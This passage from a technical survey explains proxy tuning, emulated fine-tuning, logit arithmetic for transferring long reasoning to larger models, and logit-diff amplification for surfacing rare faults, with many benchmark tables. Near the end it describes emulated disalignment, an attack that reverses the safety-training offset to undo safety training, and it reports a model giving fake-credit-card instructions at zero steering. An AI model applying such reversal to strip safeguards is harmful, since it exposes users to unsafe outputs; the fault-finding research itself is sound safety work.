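The byte-level method of Hayase and colleagues removes this obstacle. Suppose the text so far ends in "hypot". The full word might be "hypothesis" or "hypotenuse", and the token the model would have used may have begun several letters back. The program therefore collects every sequence of tokens that the tokenizer could produce and that covers the text so far, including those whose last token runs past the end. It then groups the sequences by their next byte, here "h" or "e", and adds up the probabilities in each group. This gives a distribution over the next byte, which the program can combine across models.

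The conversion makes prediction only slightly worse. On English text, OLMo2-1B scored 0.87 bits per character with the byte-level method and 0.85 with its ordinary tokens (lower is better).

Hayase and colleagues used this to steer Meta's untuned Llama 3.1 8B with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. AlpacaEval 2 tests how well a model follows instructions, and MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers.

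| | Llama 3.1 8B untuned | OLMo2-1B tuned | Llama 3.1 8B proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The combination scored 21 points higher than the better of the two models on GSM8K and 24 points higher on MMLU. This is the best evidence so far that the formula can join one model's knowledge to another's training. The GSM8K prompts included five worked examples, so that gain can't come only from teaching the large model to show its working. The untuned large model's MMLU score is less meaningful because it is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and a model of this size should have more knowledge than that suggests.

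On AlpacaEval 2, adding the large model did not improve the score, and the combination only tied with a model an eighth of its size. Hayase and colleagues did not compare the result with Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of the gap to that model the method closed.

### What commercial services return in 2026

Liu and colleagues hoped companies would let customers adapt private models using the models' output probabilities, and asked developers to share at least those. Companies have mostly restricted access to them instead.

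According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't and therefore return no log-probabilities. OpenAI cut the number of alternative tokens returned to 5 in GPT-5.2, but a developer in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.4 returned 20.

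Google added log-probabilities to its Vertex AI service in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) promoted them as a way to build more reliable applications. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests for them to previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked and then suddenly failed. J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that the Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended.

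xAI's older models return up to eight alternatives for each token, but xAI's *Chat Completions* lists the feature as unsupported from Grok 4.20 onward. Anthropic lets customers reach Claude through software written for OpenAI's service, and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* notes that it ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that part of the response empty.

Some services have offered an option called logit bias, which lets a customer add a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens before the service picks one. In principle, a program could use this option to apply the offset from the two small models without access to the large model's probabilities, although it would need a new request for every token. But xAI doesn't support the option, and Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores it.

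If a service returns a short list of tokens, that limit would prevent some of proxy tuning's more striking effects, such as making a large model use an answer format it would otherwise almost never produce. The program must also be able to add its chosen token and have the model continue from there, which Liu and colleagues could not do with GPT-3.5.

Proxy tuning is therefore of little use today for the private models that partly motivated it. It remains practical for open models, whose logits are available, when someone can afford to run the large model but not to train it. That person should compare the result with the small tuned model alone before paying to run all three models.

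## Emulated fine-tuning: why the difference between two models can stand for training

Proxy tuning takes the change that training makes to a small model's logits and adds it to a large model's logits. Experiments show that this often works, but not why a difference in logits should capture what training did. A few months before the proxy-tuning paper appeared, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They called the method emulated fine-tuning and derived its formula from a standard description of how developers train chat models.

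### The reward implied by a tuned model

Developers often fine-tune a model to increase a reward, which is a score for how good a response is. The score usually comes from a second model that has learned to predict which of two responses people prefer. Maximising the reward alone would ruin the model. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best strategy would be to put all the probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward were perfect. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises the average, over the tuned model's responses, of

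r(x, y) − β log [tuned(y | x) / original(y | x)].

Here x is the prompt, y is a whole response, r is its reward, and β sets how strongly moving away from the starting model is penalized. The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models.

To find the best possible tuned model, define a target distribution:

target(y | x) = original(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

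Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the first expression gives

β log Z(x) − β log [tuned(y | x) / target(y | x)].

The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model. The average of the second is β times the divergence of the tuned model from the target, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The best tuned model is therefore the target, which is proportional to the original model's distribution times exp(reward/β). Each extra point of reward makes a response 2.7 times as probable relative to the others when β is 1, and 7.4 times when β is 0.5. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

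The same equation also works backwards, from the models to the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [tuned(y | x) / original(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which response is better. The remaining term, β times the log-ratio of the tuned model to the original, is the implied reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) bases a training method, DPO, on this reward. DPO adjusts the language model until its log-ratio is higher for the responses people preferred, without training a separate reward model.

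Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to any fine-tuned model, including one that only learned to imitate examples. This is legitimate because, for any pair of models, the log-ratio is by construction a reward under which the tuned model is optimal. The argument therefore becomes testable only when someone uses the reward with a different model.

### Moving the reward to a larger model

Emulated fine-tuning keeps the small pair's implied reward and puts a large untuned model in the place of the original:

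combined(y | x) ∝ large untuned(y | x) × small tuned(y | x) / small untuned(y | x).

The β cancels because the implied reward contains a factor of β and the formula divides by it. When the formula is applied one token at a time and written in logits, it is exactly the proxy-tuning formula with a steering strength of 1. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) describes emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning as almost the same approach.

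Mitchell and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favours places but doesn't know which city is right, while the large untuned model knows the city but might answer with a year. With invented numbers:

| | 1955 | Paris | Another city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small untuned | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Small tuned | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Implied reward (log-ratio) | −3.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
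| Large untuned | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Combined | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

The implied reward is the same for both cities, so the choice between them comes entirely from the large model.

The derivation also explains what the steering strength means. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved that multiplying the log-ratio by a strength λ gives the model that training would ideally have produced with a penalty of β/λ, so a strength of 2 corresponds to half the penalty. They asked Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, "How do I make a fake credit card?" At a strength of 0 the model gave instructions, at 1 it warned against the idea, and at 10 the warning began to lose coherence.

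The same idea applies beyond text. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) transfers the reward implied by a pair of small models to larger flow models, which generate data such as images by gradually transforming noise.

### Whether the small pair's reward suits the large model

The log-ratio reflects the changes the small model needed, and a large model may need different ones. For example, if fine-tuning taught the small model to say "I'm not sure" when it didn't know an answer, the offset would make the large model more likely to say so even when it does know. The offset also wouldn't correct faults that only the large model has. This kind of mismatch probably explains why plain proxy tuning worked poorly with Qwen3.

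The log-ratio also overrates some very improbable tokens, as it did "NetMessage" in contrastive decoding. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) therefore multiplies the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models to use it as a reward. Emulated fine-tuning is already partly protected because it multiplies the probability ratio by the large model's probability.

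Mitchell and colleagues tested a further safeguard. They adjusted the small tuned model's probabilities only for tokens in its top-p set, multiplying each by the ratio of the large untuned model's probability to the small untuned model's. With p at 0.95, factual errors fell from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but with p at 0.9 and 0.8 they rose to about 0.35. They call the improvement at 0.95 modest, and it could easily be due to chance.

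### Whether token-by-token scaling is close enough

The derivation applies to whole responses, but in practice the program makes the probabilities sum to one at each token. This is exact if the large and small untuned models are identical, because the formula then returns the tuned model. Otherwise it is an approximation.

An example shows what it leaves out. Suppose a response can open with "Let's calculate". After that opening, the small untuned model gets the right answer 20% of the time and the small tuned model 40%, so the ratio is 2 for right answers and 0.75 for wrong ones. The large untuned model gets it right 80% of the time. Under the whole-response formula, the opening earns an extra factor of

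0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 1.75,

because the large model will probably finish well. Token-by-token scaling ignores this factor. It judges the opening by how well the small model would have continued.

Liu, Guo and colleagues tested the approximation by comparing it with real retraining. They trained a model to summarise Reddit posts with β at 0.1, then varied the strength during generation from 0.5 to 10 and retrained the model at each matching penalty. Google's PaLM 2 compared summaries of 1,000 posts, and the adjusted and retrained models performed similarly, even at strengths above 1. This is good evidence that token-by-token scaling can work. But the tuned and untuned models were the same size, so the test doesn't show how well the approximation holds when the reward is transferred to a larger model.

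*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the large model's token probabilities unchanged. The large model writes several candidate passages of a few tokens each, the search keeps those with the highest implied reward, and the large model continues from them. When a small GPT-2 pair steered larger models, this method did much better than emulated fine-tuning at summarising, but emulated fine-tuning did better at making film reviews positive if the steering strength was well chosen. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing a review's tone mostly requires small wording changes, such as replacing "hate" with "love", whereas improving a summary requires changes to longer passages.

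The search also steered chat models that were already better than the small models. The small tuned models won only about 10% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, yet the search raised Llama 3 70B's win rate from 34.4% to 37.9%. Emulated fine-tuning, where the vocabularies allowed it, mostly scored between the weak and strong models. The implied reward evidently helped a much stronger model, so at least part of the problem with emulated fine-tuning was that it applied the reward token by token.

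### Which stage of training supplies what

Mitchell and colleagues wanted more than a cheap substitute for fine-tuning. Many researchers suspected that models get their knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them how to use it. Ordinary models can't settle this, because a larger chat model has had both more pretraining and fine-tuning at a larger scale. Emulated fine-tuning separates the two:

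- Up-scaling combines a large untuned model with the log-ratio from a small pair.
- Down-scaling combines a small untuned model with the log-ratio from a large pair.

They compared both with the small and large tuned models in three families: Llama 1 with its Vicuna chat versions, Llama 2, and Falcon. The small models all had 7 billion parameters, and the largest had 65 to 180 billion. Each system answered 256 everyday requests from a dialogue collection published by Anthropic and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and, as a measure of helpfulness, estimated the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied with it.

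The results supported the suspicion. Down-scaling mostly improved helpfulness, while up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned model. This is a stricter measure than the one in the proxy-tuning study, which started from an untuned model that could barely answer. Up-scaling is also more useful in practice, since anyone able to down-scale already has the large tuned model and could just run it.

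The evidence depends heavily on GPT-4's judgments. When Mitchell and colleagues asked people to check 100 answers for errors, the people agreed with GPT-4 only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any. GPT-4 found errors in about half of the answers, so guessing would have produced agreement nearly as often. Mitchell and colleagues then examined 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This suggests the crowd workers were the weaker judges, but the researchers had a stake in the result. They did no similar check on helpfulness. The finding fits the pattern of token changes in proxy tuning, but the division is probably only a tendency, since fine-tuning on trivia questions did improve factual recall.

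### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

Once behaviour takes the form of a reward, users can combine several rewards. A request such as "How can I steal my neighbor's guitars?" sets helpfulness against harmlessness, and ordinary fine-tuning fixes the balance during training. Mitchell and colleagues instead used DPO to train two versions of Llama 2 7B, one only for helpfulness and one only for harmlessness, and mixed their implied rewards during generation. In logits the formula is

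large untuned + λ × small helpful + (1 − λ) × small harmless − small untuned.

Setting λ to 1 gives pure helpfulness, and setting it to 0 gives pure harmlessness. If the first model is also the 7B one, the untuned terms cancel and the program averages the two tuned models' logits. Moving λ between 0 and 1 traded one quality smoothly for the other, as judged by GPT-4. Using the 70B model as the base improved the trade-off, giving more helpful answers for the same share of harmful ones, but it requires running four models at every token.

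### Faster generation

In up-scaling, the small tuned model is the expert, and for most tokens its distribution is already close to the combined one. This makes it a good drafter for speculative decoding, whereas the amateur was a poor one. The two untuned models run only when the program checks the drafts.

With Llama 2 7B and 70B, drafting in blocks of eight tokens raised the speed on the Reddit questions from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output. Blocks of sixteen were slower because more of each draft was discarded. The 70B chat model alone generated about 9 tokens per second, though a drafter could speed it up too.

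### Using the contrast to write training data

If the log-ratio isolates what fine-tuning added, it should also help train other models. Developers often train a new model (the student) on responses written by a chat model (the teacher). Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, argue that these responses mix the teacher's knowledge with its skill at following instructions, and that the knowledge is mostly noise for the student. Their method, CoDIT, therefore scores each token by the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to that of its pretrained version. It also uses the plausibility constraint from contrastive decoding, with a threshold between 0.04 and 0.07.

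They used three teachers from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families to answer about 250,000 instructions from real chat logs, and trained three students on each teacher's answers. One baseline used the teacher's ordinary responses, and another used the best of five according to a separate judge. These are the average scores over the nine pairs, worked out from the published results:

| | Ordinary response | Best of five | CoDIT |
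|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 45.3 | 46.6 | 48.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 56.2 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 42.1 | 43.1 | 45.5 |
| MT-Bench | 73.7 | 73.3 | 74.5 |

CoDIT beat ordinary responses in all nine pairs on WildBench and on the unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate. Generating its data took about three times as much computation as generating ordinary responses, while choosing the best of five took ten times as much. Some of the chat-log instructions also appear in the tests, but this overlap can't explain the advantage over ordinary responses, because those answered the same instructions.

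The gains shrank under a better judge. When Ichinose and colleagues had GPT-5.5 regrade seven of the pairs on 300 WildBench questions, the average gain was 1.1 points, compared with 3.8 under the original judge, GPT-4o. One pair showed no gain. The direction is consistent, but the effect may be small.

A separate model rated the CoDIT responses no better than the ordinary ones, so the students apparently weren't just learning from better answers. Ichinose and colleagues also retrained pretrained models on responses from their own chat versions, and measured how closely the direction of the parameter change matched that of the developer's original post-training. For Olmo 3, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.132 with ordinary responses to 0.149 with CoDIT. That supports the idea that the contrast picks out the effect of post-training,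 though most of the original change is missing. The tests measured instruction-following, not factual knowledge, so they don't directly show that CoDIT left out the teacher's knowledge.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same contrast, here between a 3-billion-parameter chat model before and after DPO, to train a larger model. The larger model first learns to imitate responses generated with the contrast, then is trained with DPO to prefer those responses to its own. The table gives average scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended requests.

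| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Trained on the small tuned model's ordinary responses | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Trained on responses written with the contrast | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| With the DPO stage added | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows, because both use imitation alone. Training the larger model on the small model's ordinary responses barely improved it, while training it on responses written with the contrast added 10 to 13 points. The gains were larger when the two models were closer in size: a 7B teacher improved another 7B model much more than a 1.5B teacher did. This may be because a small model's implied reward suits a similar model best, as the first assumption of emulated fine-tuning would suggest, but the 7B teacher was also a better model.

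## Transferring long reasoning from a small model to a large one

When Liu and colleagues tested proxy tuning on maths, the answers were a few lines long. Reasoning models, which became common soon afterwards, write thousands of tokens before answering. Along the way they check their steps, find mistakes and try other approaches.

Developers train models to produce long reasoning by distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on reasoning that a stronger model wrote, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes successful attempts more likely. Both are expensive for a large model and fairly cheap for a small one, so three papers use a small reasoning model as the expert in the proxy-tuning formula. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) introduced ThinkLogit.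 *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used only experts trained by reinforcement learning, and *ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to questions about images.

| | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Steering strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLogit | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (distilled) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 |
| RAST | Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B | SimpleRL, 1.5B to 14B (reinforcement learning) | Qwen2.5 of the expert's size | 1 |
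| ProxyThinker | Qwen2.5-VL, 32B or 72B | VL-Rethinker-7B and two others (reinforcement learning) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5 |

ThinkLogit is much more sensitive to the steering strength than RAST and ProxyThinker. On AMC 2023, a set of 40 contest problems, the untuned 32B model scored 57.2% and the combination scored 62.2%. At a strength of 0.5, the combination scored only 36.6%, perhaps because half of a distilled model's offset is enough to start a long chain of reasoning but not to finish it. At 1.5, it scored 41.9%. In the July version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues also set the strength to 0 for the first 100 tokens, because steering from the start could make the text repetitive. Without this delay, the score fell to 50.9%. The October version gives the same main results, but its formula shows a constant strength. RAST worked reasonably well at any strength from 0.3 to 1.5, and ProxyThinker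 improved on its base model at strengths from 0.1 to 1.0.

### Comparing the combination with the small expert

The table shows ThinkLogit's accuracy in the October version. AIME is a contest for strong American school students, with 30 problems a year. GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The last column gives the accuracy of the 32B model after full distillation on 800,000 examples. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

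| | Untuned 32B | 1.5B expert alone | Combination | Combination, retrained expert | Distilled 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 75.4 |
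| Average | 35.0 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 43.5 | 60.2 |

The combination beat both of its parts on all six tests, so the large model contributes something. On AIME 2025, however, it beat the small expert by only about one answer in 240. On average, the combination closed 30% of the gap between the untuned and distilled 32B models, and about 35% of the gap between the small expert and the distilled 32B model.

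These scores also depend on a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, which hurts models that reason at length. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for the same 1.5B expert, 28.5% on AIME 2024 and 24.0% on AIME 2025, probably because it allowed longer answers. Both scores are also higher than the combination's. The combination would probably improve with a higher limit too, but someone choosing between it and the small model alone should first test the small model with a generous limit.

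The same doubt applies to ThinkLogit's most impressive result. With a distilled 7B model as the expert, the combination reached 35.8% on AIME 2024, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the 7B model's own score alongside it. Feng and colleagues measured that model at 56.7%. The two set-ups clearly aren't comparable, but it is quite possible that the 7B model alone would have matched the combination.

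ThinkLogit also worked with experts trained by reinforcement learning. In one test, the base model was the distilled 32B model, which was already a reasoning model, and DeepScaleR-1.5B supplied the effect of further reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025, while the expert alone scored 30.0% and 23.8%. Most of the accuracy clearly came from the large model, and the gains amount to only four and seven answers out of 240.

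RAST allows the cleanest comparison because SimpleRL models exist at every size. The table shows averages over six sets of maths problems, again calculated from the published scores.

| | 14B with 7B expert | 32B with 7B expert | 32B with 14B expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned large model | 43.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| Small expert alone | 50.9 | 50.9 | 53.5 |
| Combination | 52.0 | 53.7 | 56.2 |
| Large model after its own reinforcement learning | 53.5 | 58.8 | 58.8 |

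The combination beat the small expert in all 18 comparisons, which is good evidence that the large model helps, but its contribution is modest. Ouyang and colleagues report that RAST recovered 63% to 85% of the improvement that reinforcement learning gives the large model. However, it closed only 35% to 51% of the gap between the small expert and the large model trained with reinforcement learning. The 32B model steered by the 7B expert also did no better than the 14B expert alone, which takes far less compute to run.

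RAST raised Llama 3.1 70B from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K and a 14B Qwen model from 62.1% to 66.5% on three programming tests. Ouyang and colleagues do not list the small experts' scores for these experiments, so it isn't clear what the large models added.

In ProxyThinker, the large model usually starts out better than the small expert, so the doubt is whether the expert helps. These are the results with VL-Rethinker-7B:

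| | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B expert alone | 74.9 | 54.2 | 32.3 | 56.7 |
| 32B base model | 74.7 | 53.8 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32B combination | 78.1 | 55.1 | 39.2 | 67.1 |
| 32B after reinforcement learning | 78.8 | 56.9 | 40.5 | 65.6 |
| 72B base model | 74.8 | 55.1 | 38.1 | 68.0 |
| 72B combination | 78.1 | 58.6 | 39.5 | 68.5 |
| 72B after reinforcement learning | 80.3 | 61.7 | 43.9 | 68.8 |

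The combination beat both parts on the three maths tests. It made almost no difference on MMMU, which depends more on knowledge, but reinforcement learning didn't help much there either.

### Cost

ThinkLogit's small models slowed the 32B model from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, but the longer answers added much more time. On AIME 2025, the average answer grew from 1,103 to 5,977 tokens and took about seven times as long to generate. A model trained to reason would also write long answers, so ProxyThinker's comparison with such a model is more useful. Xiao and colleagues ran the small models in parallel with the large one and finished a test in 501 seconds, compared with 451 for the 32B model trained by reinforcement learning.

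### Training the expert on both models' mistakes

A small expert can push the large model away from an answer it would have got right. Zhang and colleagues therefore retrained the distilled expert with DPO. They sampled answers to maths problems from both models and kept cases where one was right and the other wrong:

- If the large model was right, its short answer was the preferred response and the expert's long wrong answer the rejected one.
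- If the expert was right, its long answer was preferred to the large model's short wrong one.

The expert was trained on 10,000 of these pairs. Unlike in Consistent Proxy Tuning, the other two models were not part of the sum during training, so the expert learned about the large model only from the large model's answers.

Retraining the expert raised the average score from 42.5 to 43.5. The largest gain was on the hardest MATH problems, which come from the same collection as the training questions, and the programming score fell, so the benefit seems real but narrow. It also depends on training with both kinds of pair. On AMC 2023, the score was 62.2% without retraining and 63.7% after training on both kinds. It fell to 57.2% when training used only the cases where the expert was right, and to 51.9% when it used only those where the large model was right. The main results omit the retrained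 expert's own scores, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better cooperation and how much from a better small model.

### Whether the offset brings out an ability or adds one

All three papers argue that the large model could already reason at length and that the offset brings this ability out. Ouyang and colleagues, who make the argument most fully, hold that reinforcement learning teaches a model few new facts or methods and mostly makes it more likely to use skills it already had, such as checking a result. If so, the change should be similar in small and large models, and an offset from one should work on the other.

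The rival explanation is that the small expert does the reasoning, including choosing the approach and when to turn back, while the large model only carries out the steps more reliably. The combination could beat its parts under either explanation, so the scores above don't show which is right. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which an 8B image model received a 2B model's written reasoning and then gave a short answer. The 8B model improved clearly on four of six tasks, although the 2B model's own answers were worse than the 8B model's.

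The main token-level evidence comes from RAST. Ouyang and colleagues took 50 solutions written by the 32B model after reinforcement learning and fed them to the untuned 32B model one token at a time. At 95.2% of positions, the untuned model's top choice was the token that the trained model had written. The two models differed mainly at words that begin a check, a correction or a new approach, such as "instead".

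This fits the idea that reinforcement learning changes a few important decisions, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The trained model's solutions averaged about 660 tokens on these problems, so 4.8% means roughly 30 disagreements in each, and a few of them could determine the whole approach. The untuned model was also given the trained model's solution so far at every step, and most tokens in a readable solution are easy to predict from the preceding ones, even for a model that couldn't have planned it. RAST raised the agreement only to 96.4%, removing about a quarter of the disagreements, so most of the remaining ones probably matter little.

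Zhang and colleagues counted words associated with backtracking and checking. The untuned 32B model used hardly any, and ThinkLogit used many. But the offset directly raises the probability of words such as "Wait", so the count doesn't show that useful reasoning followed. A control provides better evidence. The program replaced the end of the answer with "Wait" to make the model continue. This produced even longer answers than ThinkLogit, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 7.1%, so the small expert evidently contributes more than length.

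Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested the explanations more directly in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they found a direction that, when added to the untuned model's internal activations, made it produce that kind of step. The untuned model then wrote the answer. Where its next token differed from the reasoning model's, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add.

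For models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the improvement in maths while steering 5% to 12% of tokens. For distilled models, it recovered 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it could already perform, whereas distillation adds new ones. The conclusion is persuasive for the steps themselves, but a trained model still determined when to take each one, and timing is a large part of reasoning.

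A small experiment in ProxyThinker gave a similar result. Xiao and colleagues trained two 2B experts on the same spatial questions, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained expert scored higher on its own (61.0% against 58.4%), but its offset barely changed a 7B model's score (62.7% before and 62.5% after), while the reinforcement-learning expert's offset raised it to 66.3%.

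If an offset only brings out existing ability, it should mostly help the model find answers it would eventually have found anyway, so results over repeated attempts give another clue. ProxyThinker roughly fits this description, since it beat its base model on the first attempt but fell behind when both had many attempts. With ThinkLogit's distilled expert, by contrast, the model solved more AIME 2025 problems in four attempts than the untuned model did in sixteen. RAST somewhat complicates this pattern because its experts came from reinforcement learning, yet it sometimes beat its base model even with many attempts.

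"Bringing out" therefore fairly describes much of what RAST and ProxyThinker do, although the small expert supplies the timing. It doesn't describe ThinkLogit's main experiment well, because the expert there is distilled. Zhang and colleagues take the improvement with a 7B expert as a sign that ThinkLogit transfers the expert's specific abilities and not just a style. That interpretation fits the rival explanation better than it fits their title.

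The examples of failure also suggest that the small expert can prolong the large model's reasoning without supplying the idea needed to solve the problem. In one geometry problem, the combined model set up the equations correctly but missed the key insight, then derived the same condition repeatedly for over 1,000 tokens before guessing.

### Later tests and training with the offset

A small test in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026), covering only one set of models, gave mixed results. A fine-tuned 0.6B expert steered a 1.7B model on problems that a fine-tuned 1.7B model had found hard. With one attempt each, proxy tuning did better than trying again on CruxEval, a benchmark of questions about the behaviour of short programs, but worse on GPQA.

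Feng and colleagues' method, Direct-OPD, uses the offset to train the large model instead of steering it. The large model writes its own answers, and training raises or lowers the probability of its most likely next tokens according to the small pair's log-ratio. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Training ideally produces the distribution that emulated fine-tuning aims for, but the trained model generates text without the small pair.

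The small pair was R1-Distill-1.5B before and after reinforcement learning, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 28.5% to 51.3%. With this pair's offset, R1-Distill-7B rose from 56.7% to 63.1% and Qwen3-4B from 72.5% to 77.6%, although both started above the small expert. Training the 7B model to imitate the expert lowered its score to about 50%. These results are the best evidence that the offset contains something useful apart from the small model's own ability. The small model cannot be doing the reasoning, because it isn't running when the large one answers.

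Steering may also become less reliable late in a long answer. In Direct-OPD, training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer worked better than training on 6,000, with average AIME scores of 48.8% and 45.6% respectively for a Qwen3-1.7B model. Feng and colleagues suggest that late in an answer the text becomes unfamiliar to both small models, so their log-ratio is large but unreliable. ThinkLogit and RAST apply the offset through the end of the answer, so they could well have the same problem.

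Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), an independent group, tried Direct-OPD with larger models in *Waypoint-OPD*. Reinforcement learning had raised their 4B expert's average on seven maths contests from 24.8% to 56.1%. They also proposed a refinement that compares how the first and second halves of the expert's training changed its token preferences. It keeps the offset where the two changes were in similar directions and removes it where they were in opposite directions.

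| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 27.3 | 28.0 |
| Trained to imitate the 4B expert | 51.0 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| Direct-OPD | 54.0 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| With the refinement | 56.1 | 59.2 | 57.9 |

Direct-OPD beat imitation for all three models, and the refinement added about two points. But the finished models were close to the 4B expert, with the 8B model matching it and the 14B model three points ahead. If the large models had much greater unused ability, the offset should have taken them further past the small one. Hou and colleagues did not train the large models directly by reinforcement learning, so their results do not show how much more those models could have improved.

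## Exaggerating what fine-tuning changed in order to find rare faults

Fine-tuning can cause unwanted changes in a model, some of which appear too rarely for ordinary testing to find. If a chat model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 responses, a tester who reads 1,000 of them has about a 90% chance of seeing none, but a service that answers millions of questions a day would give such advice daily.

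Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes to make such faults common enough to notice. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, takes one model before and after fine-tuning and exaggerates the difference. At each token, the program combines the two sets of logits and samples from

softmax(tuned + α(tuned − untuned)).

This method, usually called logit-diff amplification, has the same form as O'Brien and Lewis's version of contrastive decoding. They subtracted a weaker model's logits to get better answers, whereas a tester subtracts the earlier model's logits to look for bad ones.

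The formula gives the untuned model when the steering strength α is −1 and the tuned model when α is 0. Values above 0 go beyond the tuned model and magnify whatever training added. Values below −1 go past the untuned model and make whatever training suppressed more common than it was before tuning.

### How a rare token grows

Suppose fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01. The ratio is 10, so the amplified value before rescaling is 0.01 × 10^α. To rescale it, assume that tuning left the proportions among the other tokens unchanged.

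| Steering strength | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tuned model) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 0.91 |

Rescaling hardly matters while the token is rare. Later it keeps the probability below 1, and the growth levels off.

Suppose that safety training lowered a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.001. Going one step past the untuned model, to a strength of −2, raises it to 0.093. Emulated disalignment, an attack from 2024, moves in this direction to undo safety training. The same arithmetic can also make a model safer. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes steering a protein-designing model's output away from that of a copy fine-tuned on toxic proteins.

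Because a response contains many tokens, even weak amplification can have a large effect. If amplification makes each of 30 tokens 21% more probable, the whole response becomes about 300 times as probable.

### Goodfire's three tests

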